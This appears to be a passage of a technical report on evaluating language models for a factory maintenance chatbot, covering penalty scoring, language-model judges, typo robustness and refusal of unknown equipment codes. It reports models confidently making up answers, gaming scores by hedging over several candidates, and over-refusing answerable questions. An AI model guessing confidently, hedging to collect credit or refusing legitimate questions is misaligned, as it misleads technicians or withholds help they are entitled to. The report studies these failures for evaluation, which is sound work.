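The F-score can also hide large differences in errors. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on a cleaned-up set of 1,000 of the questions. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had nearly equal F-scores, 28.3 and 28.2, but Claude answered about 16% of the questions wrongly and Gemini about 69%. Gemini's F-score was still nearly as high because it answered more questions correctly, 27.8% against 19.2%. Accuracy among attempted answers would separate the two, but a model can raise that score by attempting only the easiest questions. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), which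 covers several factuality tests, makes the same point and uses plain accuracy as its main score. No single ratio works for every purpose, so it is best to publish the five counts and let readers calculate the score they need.

### Why accuracy rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind OpenAI's comparison, argues that such scoring is one reason models keep making things up. If a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, a guess never scores worse than "I don't know", and it scores better on average if it has any chance of being right. A model that doesn't know someone's birthday still has a 1 in 365 chance of being right if it guesses a random date. Developers who tune their models to do well on such tests will therefore favour models that guess. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks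 and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

Their remedy is to subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is the confidence that the test's author wants a model to have before it answers. If a model's answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when p > t. So a model that wants the best score should answer when its confidence is above t and abstain when it is below. For t = 0.5 the penalty is 1 point, for t = 0.75 it is 3 (the 2025 preprint misprints this as 2), and for t = 0.9 it is 9. Setting t = 0 removes the penalty and brings back ordinary accuracy.

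Some school examinations have penalised wrong answers for decades. Kalai and colleagues also propose stating the threshold and the penalty in the prompt. Without this information, a cautious model and a bold one are only making different guesses about the scoring. They also propose changing how established benchmarks are scored rather than adding more specialised tests for made-up answers, because a few such tests can't outweigh the many that reward guessing.

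The factory's test differs from these benchmarks in one respect. Some of its questions concern unknown items, and its answer key counts a refusal of those as right. Guessing is therefore not always the best policy, even without a penalty. Suppose a model thinks that an odd code is a misspelling of PUMP-417 with probability p and is otherwise an unknown item. If a right refusal earns 1 point and a wrong answer costs k points, answering has an expected score of p − k(1 − p) and refusing has one of 1 − p. Answering is better when

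p > (1 + k) / (2 + k).

With no penalty, the threshold is 50%. A penalty of 3 raises it to 80%. Under the rule of Kalai and colleagues, which gives every abstention 0 points, the same penalty sets the threshold at 75%. To set the threshold at 90%, the factory needs a penalty of 8, compared with 9 under their rule.

This choice also affects how models A and B compare. If right refusals earn a point, A scores 87 − 13k and B scores 87 − 2k, so any penalty puts B ahead. If abstentions earn nothing, B scores 79 − 2k and overtakes A only when k is above 8/11, or about 0.73. A report that gives a penalised score should therefore state how many points a right refusal earned.

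### Objections to penalty scoring

Wei and colleagues, who also suggest a penalty for SimpleQA, concede that its size is arbitrary. At 9 points per error, all eight models they tested would have scored below a program that always printed "I don't know", which would have scored zero. Kalai and colleagues argue that matching the penalty to real harm is impractical for a general benchmark, but that announcing a threshold makes the grading objective even if the number is somewhat arbitrary. A factory can set a less arbitrary penalty because it can estimate what a missed service costs. It can also calculate the scores at several penalties to see where the ranking changes.

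A more serious objection is that models may ignore the stated penalty. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, told 11 leading models that they would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer, on questions from school mathematics, medicine and graduate-level science. The models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of the questions and got more than 10% wrong, even where abstaining on every question would have scored higher. Mohamadi and colleagues conclude that the penalty should be applied in training rather than stated in the prompt.

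Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, found that the wording of the prompt can affect abstention far more than the threshold does. Moon tested 12 versions of four small open models on 500 factual questions. At a stated threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of the questions on average. This rose to 91% when Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain". With that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point. The models abstained slightly less at the higher threshold when the line was left out. Larger models may follow the threshold better. According to Moon, Kalai and colleagues report in a 2026 version of their paper that four leading models abstained more as the threshold rose, though at 75% and 90% all four scored worse than they would have by always abstaining.

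Penalties still make sense for scoring despite these results, since 13 wrong service intervals do more harm than 2 whether or not the prompt affected the model's answers. But the results make it less likely that stating the penalty in the prompt is enough to make models abstain when they should. They also mean that a higher abstention rate under a stated penalty is poor evidence that a model is estimating whether its answer would be correct. Kalai and colleagues suggest checking accuracy and error rates at several thresholds, and Moon recommends also reporting which questions the model answers.

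Stating the penalty can also make the test less realistic, because technicians don't begin their questions with a scoring rule. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tests systems that look up answers in documents. It deducts 4 points per error, which makes answering worthwhile at 80% confidence or more, but it doesn't tell the systems about the penalty, so it measures how they behave as sold. The factory should also leave the penalty unstated, unless it plans to put the scoring rule in the deployed model's instructions.

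A single penalty also treats all errors as equally bad. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that dividing replies into correct, incorrect and "I don't know" ignores the size of an error. Servicing a steam relief valve every 31 days instead of every 30 is harmless, while servicing it once a year could be dangerous. The factory could penalize an interval that is too long more than one that is too short, but this would make the score more complicated.

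### Sorting the replies

All these scores depend on putting each reply in the right group. The simplest method is to have a program compare the reply with the answer key. An exact comparison marks "every 90 days" as wrong if the key contains only "90 days". A search for the key's text within the reply accepts that answer, but it also accepts "190 days" and rejects "every ninety days". Such programs detect abstentions by looking for stock phrases such as "I don't know", but models often abstain in other words.

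The usual alternative is a *language-model judge*, a second model that receives the question, the right answer and the reply, and assigns a grade. Moon compared both methods on 240 randomly chosen replies, which were labelled without knowledge of which model had written them. The judge agreed with these labels on 97% of replies. A program that accepted listed variants of the answer and looked for abstention phrases in the first sentence agreed on 84%. Much of the difference came from abstentions. In a larger set of replies, the judge classed about 20% as abstentions, and more than a third of those had no such phrase in the first sentence. Some models almost never used an explicit abstention phrase, so the program would have recorded almost no abstentions for them.

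The factory could make replies easier for the program to score by asking for a fixed format, such as an interval or "NOT LISTED". But the line Moon added was an instruction of this kind, and it raised abstention from 20% to 91%, so a fixed format is safe only if the deployed model will use it too.

Judges also make mistakes, and their average accuracy can be misleading. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded replies, 100 of each grade, and disagreed with their ChatGPT judge on only two. They also had a person answer 1,000 of the questions. The judge marked 56 of those answers incorrect, but when the researchers read them, they found that 15 were right. Those 15 were 27% of the answers marked incorrect, though only 1.5% of all the answers. The same rate of mistakes would nearly double model B's count of confident errors, from 2 to between 3 and 4. Because the judge marks so few replies as errors,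 the factory should have a person read all of them, along with a sample of the rest. This matters even more with a weaker judge, such as the 88% accurate one used in AbstentionBench, a benchmark of unanswerable questions.

Some judges are too lenient. *ABISS* (2026) tests systems that turn questions into database queries, and uses three judges to grade their replies to unanswerable questions. Two people agreed with the judges' majority on 95% of the cases, and in most of the other cases the judges accepted a reply that the people rejected. *KoSimpleQA* (2025), a Korean benchmark, found that SimpleQA's judge too readily graded irrelevant answers and garbled text as "not attempted". On the factory's test, that mistake would count nonsense about CRANE-530 as a correct refusal. To correct this, *KoSimpleQA* added examples of such replies to the judge's instructions.

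To find unclear cases, Haas and colleagues had the judge grade each reply ten times, with settings that made its output vary, and read the replies whose grades differed most. These included right answers with extra information, approximate numbers, claims that the information doesn't exist, and half-refusals. *The FACTS Leaderboard* averages three grades for each reply and lets the judge answer "unknown" when it's unclear whether the reply matches the key.

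The judge should compare equipment codes character by character. SimpleQA's instructions allow typos in people's names, so "Hyoong Won Choong" counts as Hyung Won Chung, but the same leniency with codes could lead the judge to accept PUMP-471 for PUMP-417. The judge should also receive the label from the answer key, including the code that the typist meant. Otherwise it has to decide for itself whether PMUP-417 is a typo, and the score depends on the judge's ability to read typos as well as the tested model's.

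### Hedged answers and "Did you mean …?"

Grading rules differ on replies that express doubt. Suppose a model is asked about PUMP-417 and replies, "It's either 90 or 60 days, I'm not sure which." SimpleQA's original instructions treat this reply as incorrect because it includes a wrong candidate. Haas and colleagues changed the rule so that a reply listing several candidates counts as not attempted unless it settles on one, which the judge then grades. Both rules stop a model from earning points by listing every interval in the register.

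Without such a rule, hedging can raise a system's score. In *ABISS*, the main check on the systems' database queries accepts results with extra columns, so a system can cover several readings of an ambiguous question at once. Such hedges made up 4.7% of the correct answers to ambiguous questions overall, but 29.9% in one category.

A wrong answer with a caveat, such as "I'm not sure, but I think it's 120 days", counts as incorrect under both versions of SimpleQA's rules. Under the grading instructions in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026), the judge must also ignore wording that expresses doubt and treat even a random guess as an attempt. These rules are simple, but they count a wrong answer the same whether or not it has a caveat. The factory should record which wrong answers had one, since a warned technician is more likely to check. A stock phrase such as "please confirm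 with an engineer" shouldn't count as a caveat if the model adds it to right answers just as often, because it then doesn't help the technician tell right answers from wrong ones.

A clarifying question is harder to grade because its value depends on what the user meant. The table below compares replies to PMUP-417 and PUMP-471, assuming PUMP-471 is a near-miss item rather than a typo.

| Reply | To PMUP-417 | To PUMP-471 |
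|---|---|---|
| "90 days." | Right | Confident error |
| "I take that to mean PUMP-417: 90 days." | Right | Wrong, with a caveat |
| "Did you mean PUMP-417?" | Partial recovery | Abstention |
| "That code is not in the register. The closest entry, PUMP-417, has 90 days." | Right | Right refusal |
| "That code is not in the register." | False refusal | Right refusal |

Under SimpleQA's rules, "Did you mean PUMP-417?" would count as not attempted in both columns, since it gives no interval and contradicts nothing. That is too harsh for PMUP-417, because the model has identified the machine and the technician only has to type "yes". The factory can send that "yes" automatically and grade the next reply, or count such questions separately. For PUMP-471, it can send "no, I meant PUMP-471" and check that the model then declines to give an interval.

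The fourth reply in the table is probably the most useful when the model can't tell a typo from a new code, but it is easy to misgrade. A program that searches for "90 days" would count it as a confident error about PUMP-471, while one that searches for "not in the register" would count it as a false refusal of PMUP-417. A judge can grade both cases correctly if its instructions include this reply as an example and tell it to check which code the reply gives the interval for.

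## How well do language models cope with typos?

Language models answer many misspelled questions correctly, but typos lower their accuracy in nearly every published test. Most of these tests scatter typos across the whole question, so they measure the effect of typos in ordinary words ("How ofetn should we service PUMP-417?") more than typos in an item's name ("PMUP-417").

### What a typo does to the input

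Before a language model processes text, a program called a *tokenizer* cuts it into tokens from a fixed list, and the model receives a number for each token instead of the letters. A common word is often a single token, but its misspelling is rarely on the list, so the tokenizer splits it into smaller pieces. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "young", which is one token, and its misspelling "youneg", which is split into "you" and "neg".

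The model then has to work out the word from its pieces. It processes tokens in a series of layers, and *From Tokens to Words* (2024) presents evidence that it combines the pieces into a word mainly in the early and middle layers, as if looking them up in an internal dictionary. The process doesn't always work. For 23% of the words made up of several tokens, the researchers could not recover the word from the model's internal state at its last token.

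Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, studied such failures by splitting correctly spelled words in unusual places. When they split "advanced" into "ad" and "vanced", Llama 2 (7B) predicted continuations such as "technology", much as it did for the whole word. When they split it into "advance" and "d", the model predicted "raft" and "iet", apparently because it took the "d" for the start of a new word. So a model can misread a correctly spelled word when it is split into unfamiliar pieces. The method compares each split word with a one-token version, so it can't be used on most technical terms and rare names, or on PUMP-417.

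Context helps models understand misspelled words. Tsuji and colleagues gave models dictionary definitions such as "a young swan", asked for the word ("cygnet"), and inserted a stray character into the most important word of the definition. The smallest Gemma 2 model (2B) still solved 86% of the definitions it had solved without typos, and the largest (27B) solved 95%. The researchers then looked for neurons, the model's individual computing units, that were more active when the input had a typo. Those in the early and late layers seemed to rely on neighbouring pieces, and those in the middle layers on the wider context. Switching off the 0.5% of neurons that responded most specifically to typos cut the small model's accuracy from 86% to 73% on misspelled definitions and from 100% to 84% on clean ones, so these neurons matter for ordinary text too.

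A short code gives the model much less information for correcting a typo. In PMUP-417, the letters and the word "service" both suggest a pump, but nothing else in the question indicates the digits. If the technician types PUMP-471 instead of PUMP-417, the tokenizer may well produce pieces as ordinary as those of the correct code, with no sign of an error. The model can recover only if it has learned the register well enough to tell that it contains PUMP-417 but not PUMP-471.

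*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that typos do the most harm to information that appears only once. Zhu and colleagues swapped two neighbouring letters in 10% of the words in each question. Llama-3.1 (8B) lost 8 percentage points on yes/no questions about a passage and 28 points on school mathematics problems. The fragments of misspelled words drew a disproportionate share of the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token influences the others. But that share was larger for the passages than for the mathematics, so it can't explain the difference. Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to whether the model can find the lost information elsewhere in the prompt. A passage may repeat a fact, but a mathematics problem usually gives each number only once, just as a technician usually types the code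 only once. Most of the failures involved numbers, though if some typos changed the numbers themselves, no model could have recovered the right answer.

Zhu and colleagues tried to restore the accuracy lost to typos by running a spellchecker, having the model correct the question first, and asking it to reason step by step. None of these methods worked consistently.

### Losses by task

The study that introduced the MulTypo generator in October 2025 compares the broadest range of tasks. Zhao and colleagues tested 18 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families, with 1 to 13 billion parameters, in 12 languages. They left the instructions free of typos. The next table shows the scores of Gemma 3 (4B) by the share of words with typos. Each score is an average over whichever of English, German, French and Hindi were available for the task.

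| Task | 10% typos | 40% typos | 70% typos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language inference (does one sentence follow from another?) | 55.8 | 49.3 | 43.2 |
| Reading comprehension | 76.6 | 64.9 | 61.9 |
| Exam questions | 43.4 | 37.5 | 31.3 |
| School mathematics | 53.8 | 42.7 | 38.8 |
| Translation | 35.4 | 31.4 | 29.7 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that typos hurt performance on reasoning tasks more than on natural language inference. Averaged over languages, the Qwen models' natural language inference score barely changed at a 10% typo rate, while their mathematics score fell from about 40 without typos to about 27 at a 70% rate. Altered numbers can't explain the drop in mathematics, because MulTypo doesn't put typos in numbers.

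At high typo rates, comparing raw scores understates how much typos hurt natural language inference relative to mathematics. Inference has three possible answers, so guessing scores about 33%, whereas guessing the answer to a mathematics problem scores almost nothing. Between the 10% and 70% typo rates, Gemma 3 (4B) lost 12.6 points on inference and 15 on mathematics, but the inference loss was more than half of its margin over guessing, compared with 28% for mathematics.

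Typos generally affected larger models less. At the 10% typo rate, the smallest Gemma models lost 9.9% of their clean score and the largest lost 3.7%, though the Qwen models showed no such trend. Adding more worked examples to the prompt raised scores but didn't narrow the gap between clean and misspelled questions. The loss also varied by language. The Qwen models lost 5.6% in English and 17.5% in Bengali, so English results aren't a reliable guide for a factory whose technicians write in Bengali.

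### Recognising the request

Recognising the kind of request a user is making is easier for a chatbot than identifying a machine. Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026), in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, tested 41 open models with up to 9 billion parameters. Each model had to match 500 voice assistant requests to a list of 60 intents, first with clean text and then with four kinds of noise. Among the 28 models that got more than 30% of the clean requests right, lowercase text made no difference and missing punctuation made almost none. Swapping neighbouring words lowered accuracy by 2.2% on average. Typos lowered it the most, by amounts that varied widely between models.

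A model can be accurate on clean text and still not be robust to typos. Qwen2-7B-Instruct had the highest accuracy on clean text, 71.8%, but lost 11.7% with typos. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct started at 62.4% and lost only 1.3%.

The paper gives these losses in percentage points, but accuracy on 500 requests moves in steps of 0.2 points, so it can't fall by 1.3 or 11.7. The figures do fit as percentages of each model's clean accuracy, since 42 fewer right answers out of 359 is a loss of 11.7%, and 4 fewer out of 312 is a loss of 1.3%. If so, Qwen2-7B-Instruct was still more accurate on misspelled requests, with 63.4% against 61.6% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Ganesh and colleagues recommend Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for users who make many typos, but on these numbers Qwen2-7B-Instruct would serve them slightly better.

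They also generated the typos with only one random seed, as they acknowledge. A net loss of four answers is so small that another seed could easily give a very different ratio between the two models.

Older results suggest that typos impair a model's recognition of names more than its recognition of intent. When Sengupta and colleagues misspelled words in flight queries, BERT's accuracy in recognising the intent fell only from 98.8% to 97.3%, but its score for picking out details such as cities fell by 9.1 points out of 100. By analogy, a model may understand that a technician wants a service interval but misidentify the machine.

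### Tests of frontier models in 2026

Stronger models also lose accuracy. The next table shows Zhu and colleagues' averages across four benchmarks, along with results from *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions.

| Model | Test | Words with typos | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | Four benchmarks | 10% | 90.8% | 81.5% |
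| GPT-5.4, reasoning on | Four benchmarks | 10% | 90.5% | 75.8% |
| GPT-5-thinking-nano | MMLU | 5% | 91.3% | 86.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | MMLU | 5% | 82.1% | 74.9% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | MMLU | 5% | 66.7% | 51.0% |

The GPT-5.4 figures are for typos that replace a letter with one from a neighbouring key. Swapped letters lowered the score less, by 5.0 points with reasoning off and 8.7 with it on. Both kinds of typo lowered GPT-5.4's score more with reasoning on, although one might expect reasoning before answering to give a model more chance to notice and correct a typo.

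In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) found a smaller effect for Claude Opus 4.5, whose MMLU score fell by roughly 2% from typos alone. They also tested other changes to words, such as splitting or merging them. Averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks, the most harmful of these changes lowered the score of Claude Opus 4.5 by 6.5 points and that of GPT-5, with minimal reasoning, by 9.3 points. These worst cases overstate the harm of an ordinary typo. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, which may do better.

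### When the typo is in the name

The closest published match to the factory's problem is RedirectQA, a test that changes only the name in a question. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) built it from Wikipedia's redirects, which send readers who type an alternative or wrong name to the right article. Each question appears once with the article's title and once with the other name, and the right answer stays the same. For example, Pythia-12B, an older open model, correctly gave Stan Coveleski's occupation as baseball player but answered "actor" when the name was spelled "Stan Covaleski".

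Nishida and colleagues tested 13 models, including GPT-4o mini and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model, and all of them sometimes got a question right when it used one name for an entity and wrong when it used another. Small differences in accents, punctuation or capitals changed the outcome least often. Aliases and abbreviations changed it most often, and initialisms such as "NYT" were especially difficult. Common errors generally fell in between, but that result is only a rough guide to typos because the group mixes 978 misspellings with similar numbers of wrong capitals and wrong names, such as "Christian Ronaldo".

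For ten models with public training data, the researchers also counted how often the names appeared in that data. Models were more accurate when the data mentioned the person or thing often, under any name, and when it often contained the exact form of the name used in the question. Both correlations were weak, at most about 0.25, but they suggest that RedirectQA is easier than the factory's task. RedirectQA's misspellings are common enough for Wikipedia to list them, so the models may have seen many of them in pretraining, whereas PMUP-417 probably doesn't appear in any public text.

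In a separate check, Nishida and colleagues asked Pythia-12B whether two names belonged together. It accepted only a third of the true pairs and rejected 71% of the false ones. These results are poor evidence about typos because half of the false pairs came from changing one character of a name at random. A typo generator misspells known items the same way, but here a pair with such a misspelling counts as a mismatch.

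### Wrong item, generic answer or false refusal?

A model can fail on PMUP-417 in at least three ways.

| Reply to PMUP-417 | Failure |
|---|---|
| "60 days." (the interval for PUMP-902) | Wrong item |
| "Most pumps need servicing every three to six months." | Generic answer |
| "That code is not in the register." | False refusal |

Published results rarely distinguish between kinds of failure. Zhao and colleagues report only lower scores, as do Zhu and colleagues. In the multiple-choice tests, the model has to pick a letter, so a wrong choice doesn't show whether it misread a word or reasoned incorrectly. Ganesh and colleagues told models to reply only with an intent from a list, and counted invalid replies as wrong rather than separately. RedirectQA's scoring program looks for an accepted answer in the reply, so it would mark "I don't know" and a wrong answer such as "actor" as the same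 failure.

Individual examples are more informative. The earlier Jais model that answered about hunting instead of fasting had clearly picked the wrong item. Pythia-12B's answer "actor" is harder to classify, because the model may have confused Coveleski with someone else, or failed to recognise the name and guessed a common occupation. To avoid this ambiguity, the factory should give each machine in its test a different interval, so that a wrong answer shows which machine the model confused with the one in the question.

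A model may also notice a typo without recovering from it. In *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026), GPT-4.1-nano began several answers to misspelled legal questions with "Likely a typo...", although the prompt asked only for the chosen option. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, most of GPT-5-thinking-nano's reasoning suggested that it had detected the typos, but its accuracy still fell by nearly 5 points. The factory should therefore give credit for the right interval, not just for a remark that the code looks misspelled.

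## Do models that cope with typos also refuse what they do not know?

A model's score on misspelled questions is a poor predictor of whether it refuses unknown items. Most studies test only one of these abilities, but *Expect the Unexpected* (Kamble, Russak and colleagues, 2025) tested versions of both on the same 24 models. How often a model refuses depends heavily on why the question has no answer, so some results on refusal alone come first.

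### Invented names

The published test closest to the factory's CRANE-530 is the part of *HalluLens* that asks about things that don't exist. Its researchers made 8,000 names, such as the animal "Penapis lusitanica", by swapping words between the real names of animals, plants, bacteria and medicines. They had language models make up another 1,950 names of businesses, events and products, such as a Hong Kong bookstore called Storyhouse, and searched the web to check that nothing had those names. The questions are worded as if the thing exists, and a judge model decides whether the reply also treats it as real. The judge's decisions matched people's in about 95% of cases.

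The next table shows how often six of the 13 tested models accepted the invented names. The last column comes from a separate set of 5,000 questions with answers in Wikipedia.

| Model | Accepted names mixed from real parts | Accepted wholly invented names | Average | Abstained on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (405B) | 11% | 2% | 7% | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 20% | 7% | 13% | 83% |
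| Qwen 2.5 (14B) | 48% | 11% | 30% | 16% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 69% | 10% | 40% | 64% |
| GPT-4o | 66% | 19% | 42% | 4% |
| Mistral (7B) | 95% | 78% | 86% | 8% |

All 13 models accepted the mixed names more often than the wholly invented ones, on average 58% of the time compared with 24%. Familiar parts may make a name more believable, in which case an unregistered PUMP-530 would be harder to refuse than CRANE-530. But the mixed names are mostly species and medicines, while the wholly invented ones are mostly businesses and events, so the difference in subject matter could also explain the gap.

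Models that accepted few invented names also tended to abstain on questions they should have answered. Across the 13 models, the correlation between the last two columns is −0.70, where −1 is a perfect inverse linear relation and 0 is no linear relation. Some of the low acceptance rates therefore reflect a general reluctance to answer. Reluctance doesn't explain all the differences between models, since Qwen 2.5 (14B) did better than Claude 3 Haiku on both measures. The last column overstates false refusals, because a model may have been trained on a Wikipedia article without retaining the fact being tested.

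A model can also refuse a question about an unknown item without recognizing that the item is unknown. The Gemma models gave no information about invented medicines, but they decline questions about real medicines too. If the factory's model refused every question about cranes, it would pass the CRANE-530 test for the same reason. All 13 models date from 2024, so the acceptance rates are a poor guide to current frontier models.

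### Off-topic requests and missing information

Off-topic requests should be easier to refuse than plausible names. Lei and colleagues gave each model 21 narrow roles and report that models failed to refuse 12.24% of plainly off-topic questions on average. That figure matches the average for only the three large models they name with it, Llama 3.3 (70B), Qwen 3 (235B) and Gemma 3 (27B). Across all 12 models in their main English comparison, the failure rate was about 30%. Among the closed models, the rate was lowest for Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.1%), GPT-5 (1.6%) and Claude Opus 4.1 (4.9%), while the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku failed to refuse 92%.

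Lei and colleagues also tried adding a reminder after each question telling the model to return to its original instructions, and the effect differed between models. Llama 3.3 (70B) refused 98% of off-topic questions instead of 70%, and still accepted 98% of the questions that fitted its role. Gemma 3 (27B) already refused 94% of off-topic questions, and the reminder raised this by only 3 points, while the share of suitable questions it accepted fell from 74% to 37%.

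Questions can also be on topic but lack an answer. In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested over 30 models on questions that came with documents. They started from 100 questions that the leading models all answered correctly from a single document, then altered the question or the document to make 1,600 test cases. Some alterations removed a necessary fact, such as the name of a company's chief executive. Others made the question assume something that the document contradicts, such as the existence of a division on Mars. The mildest alterations left the question answerable, so models should still have answered it. In a second set of 1,506 cases, each question came with several documents.

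The best model on the single-document set, Claude 4 Sonnet, refused for the right reason in 73.0% of the cases that called for refusal. On the multi-document set, DeepSeek-R1 did best, with 47.4%. The models refused more often than these figures show, because refusals for the wrong reason don't count. Whether the model refused at all would matter more to the factory than its reason for refusing.

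On that simpler measure, models did much worse with multiple documents. When a necessary fact was missing, they still answered 56.9% of the multi-document questions on average, compared with 11.5% of the single-document ones. Muhamed and colleagues also describe cases in which an irrelevant passage drew the model away from the relevant one. A fine-tuned model is given no documents, but its register may contain hundreds of similar entries, any of which could supply a wrong interval.

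Models answered only about two-thirds of the mildly altered single-document questions, and most of the refusals cited missing information. GPT-4o failed to refuse only 4.3% of the questions it should have refused, but it also refused more than 60% of the answerable ones. Across models, those that missed fewer refusals tended to refuse more answerable questions (a correlation of −0.78, close to the −0.70 in *HalluLens*). The mild alterations include ambiguous words that the context makes clear and small discrepancies between numbers, but not typos.

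Larger models were not reliably better at refusing. Between the 4-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 1.5, accuracy on answerable questions rose from 13.0% to 56.1%, but accuracy on refusals stayed below 17% at every size up to 72 billion. By contrast, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 was about three times as accurate on refusals as the 8-billion one, but slightly less accurate on answers. A factory that replaces its model with a larger one therefore has to test refusal again, even if the new model answers more questions correctly.

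### Current frontier models

The most recent figures come from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of factual knowledge with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software engineering. A model's net score is its percentage of right answers minus its percentage of wrong ones, so abstaining neither raises nor lowers it. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares AI models, released the test in November 2025 and reported that the best models scored only slightly above 0, so they gave nearly as many wrong answers as right ones.

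Scores have since risen sharply. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 version without the questions that had become too easy, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a net score of 67. It answers 79% correctly, so it must answer about 79 − 67 = 12% wrongly and leave about 9% unanswered or only partly answered. When it doesn't give the right answer, it gives a wrong one about 12/21 = 57% of the time. Because the published figures are rounded, the true rate could be between about 51% and 63%.

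Artificial Analysis calls this rate the hallucination rate. It is much lower for Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, which give a wrong answer only 4% of the time when they don't give the right one. So the model with the most knowledge is far from the best at abstaining when it doesn't know the answer. But a low rate alone doesn't make a model useful, since one that always abstained would score 0%. LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest rate, at 8%, but it has only about 1.7 billion parameters if its name is accurate, and it probably knows few of the answers.

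A newer version of a model can abstain less than the one before it. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions it had to answer from memory. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower. Two months earlier, Anthropic had found a surprising number of cases where Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure of.

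Like SimpleQA, AA-Omniscience contains only questions that have answers, so it has no counterpart to CRANE-530. It also has no misspelled questions.

### A test of answering and refusing

Kamble and colleagues built FailSafeQA to test both whether models cope with typos and whether they refuse what they do not know. It has 220 examples, each with a question and a long extract from an American company's annual report. The model has to answer from the extract. Llama 3.1 (405B) wrote the questions and most of their variants, and the researchers filtered its output. Each example appears in seven versions.

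| Version | What changes | Right reply |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Nothing | Answer |
| Misspelled | The question has spelling or spacing errors | Answer |
| Incomplete | The question is cut down to something like a search query | Answer |
| "Out-of-domain" | The question uses everyday words instead of financial terms | Answer |
| Badly scanned | The document has simulated scanning errors | Answer |
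| Missing document | The prompt has no document | Refuse |
| Irrelevant document | The document has nothing to do with the question | Refuse |

The label "out-of-domain" is misleading here because it refers to questions reworded as someone without financial expertise would ask them. For example, "What is the primary reason for the revenue increase in 2017?" becomes "Why did the company make more money in 2017?", which has the same answer. In *OffTopicEval*, the label refers to questions that the model should refuse, so anyone who combines the two datasets by label would mark correct answers as errors.

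A judge model, Qwen 2.5 (72B), rates each reply from 1 to 6. A rating of at least 4 counts as a pass. For a question with an answer, that means a relevant reply with nothing made up. For one without, it means a refusal. If c is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, *robustness* is

R = (1/n) Σᵢ minⱼ c(i, j),

where n is the number of examples and j runs over the five answerable versions. The minimum makes this a strict measure, since an example counts only if the model passes all five versions. *Context grounding* is the average pass rate on the two unanswerable versions:

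G = (1/2n) Σᵢ [c(i, missing) + c(i, irrelevant)].

The *compliance* score combines them as

(1 + β²)RG / (β²G + R).

It works like the F1 score for abstention, but the parameter β sets the relative weight of the two parts. Kamble and colleagues chose β = 0.5, which gives more weight to refusing. The next table has six of the 24 models.

| Model | Misspelled questions | Robustness | Grounding | Compliance |
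|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palmyra-Fin-128k | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Qwen 2.5 (32B) | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| o3-mini | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| Phi-3-medium | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.30 | 0.34 |

GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 (32B) have the same score on misspelled questions and the same robustness, but GPT-4o refused properly in 47% of the unanswerable cases and Qwen in 79%.

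Palmyra-Fin, the model with the best compliance score, is made by Writer, which employs the paper's authors. Recalculated from the rounded scores, its compliance is 0.806, against 0.801 for Qwen 2.5 (32B). If robustness and grounding had equal weight (β = 1), Qwen would lead by 0.819 to 0.815. Both differences are too small to mean much with 220 examples. The judge is also a Qwen model and was one of the 24 models tested, so it may have favoured replies that resemble its own. Writer has published the dataset and the judge's instructions, so others can repeat the test with a different judge.

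Robustness measures typo handling only loosely. Misspellings lowered the average score on the original questions by little more than one percentage point, from about 93% to 92%, and three models scored slightly higher with them. Badly scanned documents and everyday wording lowered scores more. o3-mini's robustness equals its score on scanned documents, 0.90, so almost every example it failed in another version was one it also failed when the document was badly scanned.

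### Do robust models refuse less?

Kamble and colleagues suggest that models have to trade robustness against grounding. Their main example is o3-mini, which had the highest robustness but failed to refuse properly in 41% of the unanswerable cases, which they describe as fabricating information. They add that a negative correlation between the two abilities is a hypothesis that needs more research.

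Their own results don't support it. Across all 24 models, robustness and grounding correlate at about +0.38, so the more robust models were somewhat better at refusing on average. Even o3-mini scored slightly above the grounding average of 0.53. With so few models, a standard 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.03 to +0.68, and the real uncertainty is larger because many of the models are closely related.

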